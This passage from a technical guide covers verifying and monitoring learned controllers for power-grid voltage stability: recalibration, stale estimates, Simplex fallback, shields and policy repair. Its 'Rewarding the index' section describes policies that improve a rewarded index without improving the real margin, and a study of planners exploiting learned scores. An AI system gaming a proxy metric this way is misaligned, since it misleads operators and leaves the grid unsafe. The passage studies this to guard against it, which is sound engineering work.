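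| Neural network that predicts the margin | Recompute the training margins, retrain, then recalibrate |

The simulator test in the first row is easy to forget because the formula doesn't change, but in the tests above, retraining alone raised the bias from 0.02 to 0.08 pu.

The policy must stay fixed while engineers collect the runs for recalibration. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), which is about learned models of learning dynamics, requires the model, the prediction rule and the policy to be fixed before calibration and to stay fixed, with a new calibration after any update. A controller that learns continuously never meets this condition. Its owner can instead update it in steps, keeping the old version in control of the system while engineers freeze and calibrate the new one.

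If the safety distance itself affects the policy, the formula given earlier applies when the newly measured error q is smaller than the present distance r. For the opposite case, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use

r_next = (q − κr) / (1 − κ)

With r = 1.0, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.5, the next distance is 1.4 rather than 1.2.

Full recomputation can sometimes reuse earlier work. Many verifiers split the range of inputs into smaller and smaller pieces until they can determine whether the required property holds on each one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts checking an updated network from a modified version of the old network's splits, instead of from the undivided range. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) gives conditions under which a changed network does not need to be completely re-verified, and reports an initial laboratory experiment.

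The scalar loop from the section on reachable sets shows how such a condition can work. The calculation proved that every state within 0.1 of the target moves to within 0.07 of it, which leaves 0.03 to spare. Because the plant subtracts the command directly, these states will still stay within 0.1 of the target after any update that changes the command by at most 0.03 everywhere in that range. The engineer then only has to bound the difference between the old and new networks.

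Another option is to produce the certificate during training. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a network to copy an optimiser's commands to wind turbines. While training it, they also search for a Lyapunov function that decreases at every step, which makes stability a condition on the network's weights. A retrained network would have to satisfy the condition again. The proof covers a linear model with four state variables, so they also test the controller in a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid. They claim in the abstract that frequency always stays within its limits, but in the list of contributions they claim only that it stays "close to" them.

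### When the answer is late

Operators need a margin estimate early enough to act on it. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires transmission operators to assess the system at least every 30 minutes. This assessment includes tools such as real-time contingency analysis, which simulates possible outages (PNNL, 2024). The example line goes from normal operation to collapse in 25 minutes, so the entire sequence could occur between two assessments.

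Operators can work faster than the rule requires. According to *Mitigating SOL and IROL Exceedances* (CAISO, 2020), California's grid operator estimated the state of its grid and analysed outages every 5 minutes, and also used the estimate in its voltage-stability analysis. Even at that rate, if an index first moves at minute 15, the operator might not see the change until the voltage is at its limit.

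If a calculation does not finish, the display should show "unknown", not the last value. Suppose the calculation stops at minute 10, when the margin is 0.75 pu, and the true margin falls to 0.35 pu over the next eight minutes. A frozen display would then show more than twice the true margin. The display should also show "unknown" when a verifier returns no verdict or an infinite bound.

If the fastest possible load growth is known, the engineer can show a lower bound beside "unknown". For example, if load can grow by at most 0.06 pu a minute, a margin of 0.75 pu will still be at least 0.45 pu five minutes later. The bound stops being valid as soon as there is an outage or a change of policy.

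Operators also need a plan for longer gaps. FERC and ERO's *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2021) advises them to decide in advance when to start an alternative assessment, with 10 and 15 minutes as examples, and to train and drill for it. The alarm system can fail too. NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* concerns standards that require notifying operators if the alarm processor stops working.

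### When two measures disagree

Two measures may disagree because they use different limits, directions or assumptions about control. For example, a positive best-response margin and a negative policy margin can both be correct, and together they suggest that the installed policy is the problem.

If the Thévenin ratio is healthy but the reactive reserve is nearly exhausted, the controller is usually holding the voltage up, so the operator should judge the margin by the reserve. If a local index worsens while the model-based margin stays the same, the model may still show a tripped line as in service or use the wrong device limit.

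The margin guaranteed by a reachable set should be no larger than the smallest margin seen in simulation. If the closest simulated run stays 0.03 pu from a voltage limit and the reachable set guarantees 0.01 pu, the true margin lies between the two. But if the reachable set guarantees 0.03 pu and a run comes within 0.01 pu of the limit, the guarantee is wrong, at least for the system that produced the run. The engineer should withdraw the guarantee until the cause is clear, and it is safer to act on the smaller margin in the meantime.

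### Rewarding the index

A policy trained for safety by rewarding a good index can learn to improve the index without improving the margin. On the example line at a load of 1.2 pu, the original policy injects 0.18 pu of reactive power and the line index L is 0.18, where lower is better. Injecting the full 0.5 pu lowers L to −0.14, but the line still collapses at a load of 2.45 pu, and the voltage rises to 1.08 pu, above its upper limit of 1.05.

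Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this effect in simulated robots. Their planner takes a plan from a policy copied from recorded data, samples 256 variations of it, scores them with a network trained on preference labels, and favours the highest-scoring ones. For a running robot, searching harder for a high score cut the true return from 480 to 262. With the true reward as the score, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980, so the learned score caused the drop. In a drawer-opening task with 300 human-labelled comparisons, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at every harder search setting, while the copied policy opened it in all 10 of its runs.

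Ordinary accuracy tests gave no warning. Across the tasks, the learned scores agreed with 75 to 97% of held-out labels, while harder search cut the true return by up to 76%. The reason is that held-out examples do not represent the plans that a search picks out. Bakshi and Bose prove that

| true gain − apparent gain | ≤ σ · s

where σ is the spread of the score's error across the candidate plans and s measures how strongly the planner favours some plans over others. If it weights all plans equally, s is zero. If it picks the single best of 256, s is about 16. An error common to all plans does no harm because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

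For a grid index, a constant bias therefore matters less in training than an error that depends on what the policy does. The error in the grid-side Thévenin estimate depends on the policy's actions, and it ranged from −0.12 to +0.13 pu in a single run of the first test above.

Labeling the planner's own trajectories was the most effective remedy in the experiments. For a grid, this would mean computing true margins for the states that the new policy reaches. A cautious search rule, calibrated on 100 ranked pairs of plans, was the safest fix tested. It kept 86 to 94% of the copied policy's return in two tasks, but not searching would have done better in those tasks.

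The best evidence from power systems is more encouraging. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* rewards a policy for the damping ratio, which describes how quickly oscillations die away. If an oscillation decays at rate a and has angular frequency ω, the ratio is

ζ = a / √(a² + ω²)

In the trained policy's best episode, the damping ratio ζ was 15.4%, compared with 7.8% for a policy that acts only when lines are, or could become, overloaded. At these ratios, each swing is 38% as large as the previous one under the trained policy and 61% as large under the other policy.

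The study also checked the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last before the generators lose synchronism. The reward did not include it, yet it was longer under the trained policy than under the mostly idle policy in all 20 episodes compared. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the damping reward, because the baseline was not an otherwise identical agent trained without it. The test grid had only nine buses.

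Other results are less independent of the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues report higher robustness scores and more frequent satisfaction than earlier methods that used robustness as a reward, but satisfaction is the sign of the same score. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) trains a policy to disconnect load, using a reward that includes a barrier function for the safety bounds. On a 39-bus model, voltage recovered even in events absent from training. This shows that the policy can handle new faults, but voltage recovery is close to what the reward measured.

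Beirami and Islam kept the temporal-logic score out of their reward so that a separate filter could enforce it, but the reward included a bonus for staying within 5% of the target speed, the same band their easiest test used. An engineer who wants an independent check should choose a measure with a different formula and keep it out of training.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture described earlier, the switching threshold applies to the backup's margin. It must cover the estimate's error and the time lost before the backup takes effect:

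threshold = e + v · (t_age + t_switch)

Here e is the worst optimistic error, v is the fastest rate at which the margin shrinks, t_age is the maximum age of an estimate, and t_switch is the time the backup needs. If e is 0.30 pu on the example line, v is 0.05 pu per minute, estimates can be 5 minutes old, and the backup takes 2 minutes, the threshold is 0.65 pu.

The backup also has to provide more margin to collapse than the learned policy does. Under a simple rule that injects three times the voltage shortfall, up to the same 0.5 pu limit, the system still collapses at 2.45 pu, so switching to that rule adds no margin. The backup plan for this line therefore has to include disconnecting load.

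Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested Simplex on a physical pendulum and a rover. For the pendulum, they set the boundary from an estimate of the states from which the backup can recover. For the rover, whose dangers are harder to put into equations, they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The neural network runs in one isolated part of the computer, and the monitor and backup in another. The system can also switch to the backup if the network misses a deadline, and the same mechanism could handle a margin calculation that fails to finish.

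Switching back and forth can make the system unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, which returns control to the network only at a higher margin than the one that triggered the switch, for example 0.85 pu after a switch at 0.65 pu. Nesti and colleagues note that engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and later used it for updating controllers in service. Simplex can therefore protect the plant during the first weeks with new weights.

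A shield intervenes less, blocking only the actions after which no controller could guarantee safety. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends shields to limits on speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of position. A car one metre from a wall is safe when parked but not at high speed, so position alone does not determine which actions to block. The paper proves that enforcing a limit on the k-th derivative requires a memory of k states. With 100 possible positions, an acceleration limit needs a table of 10,000 histories. The standard construction stores one more state, so it needs a million histories.

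### Repairing a policy after failed verification

If a reachable-set calculation can't prove that a policy is safe, retraining may fix the failure but create new ones elsewhere, and blocking the last action before the violation may be too late. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) instead search backwards for the latest point at which a change still helps.

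The car from the section on value functions is an example. It starts 50 m from a wall at 20 m/s, its policy brakes at 3 m/s², and it hits the wall after 3.3 seconds. If the controller acts once a second, its last chance to act before the crash is at 3 seconds, when full braking at 5 m/s² would need 12.1 m and only 3.5 m remain. At 2 seconds, it would need 19.6 m and 16 m remain. At 1 second, it would need 28.9 m and 31.5 m remain, so the repair has to start then, more than two seconds before the crash.

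The method, ReachECO, does this for sets of states:

1. **Find the failure.** It advances the reachable set until the policy's next action could lead to a violation.
2. **Search for another action.** If no alternative is safe, it goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
3. **Combine the repairs.** Two failures may call for different actions in the same group of states, so the software looks for a set of changes that satisfies both.
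4. **Verify again.** It resumes the calculation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

If the search finds no repair, the result is "unknown", which doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe.

ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers in simulations of cruise control, docking and steering a car. It requires a policy that divides the states into a finite number of cells and assigns one action to each. Kresse and colleagues use a type of learned controller that converts exactly into a logic circuit, so they can change individual cells without altering the rest of the policy. An ordinary neural network has no such cells, and changing its weights to correct one action can alter its actions in many other states.
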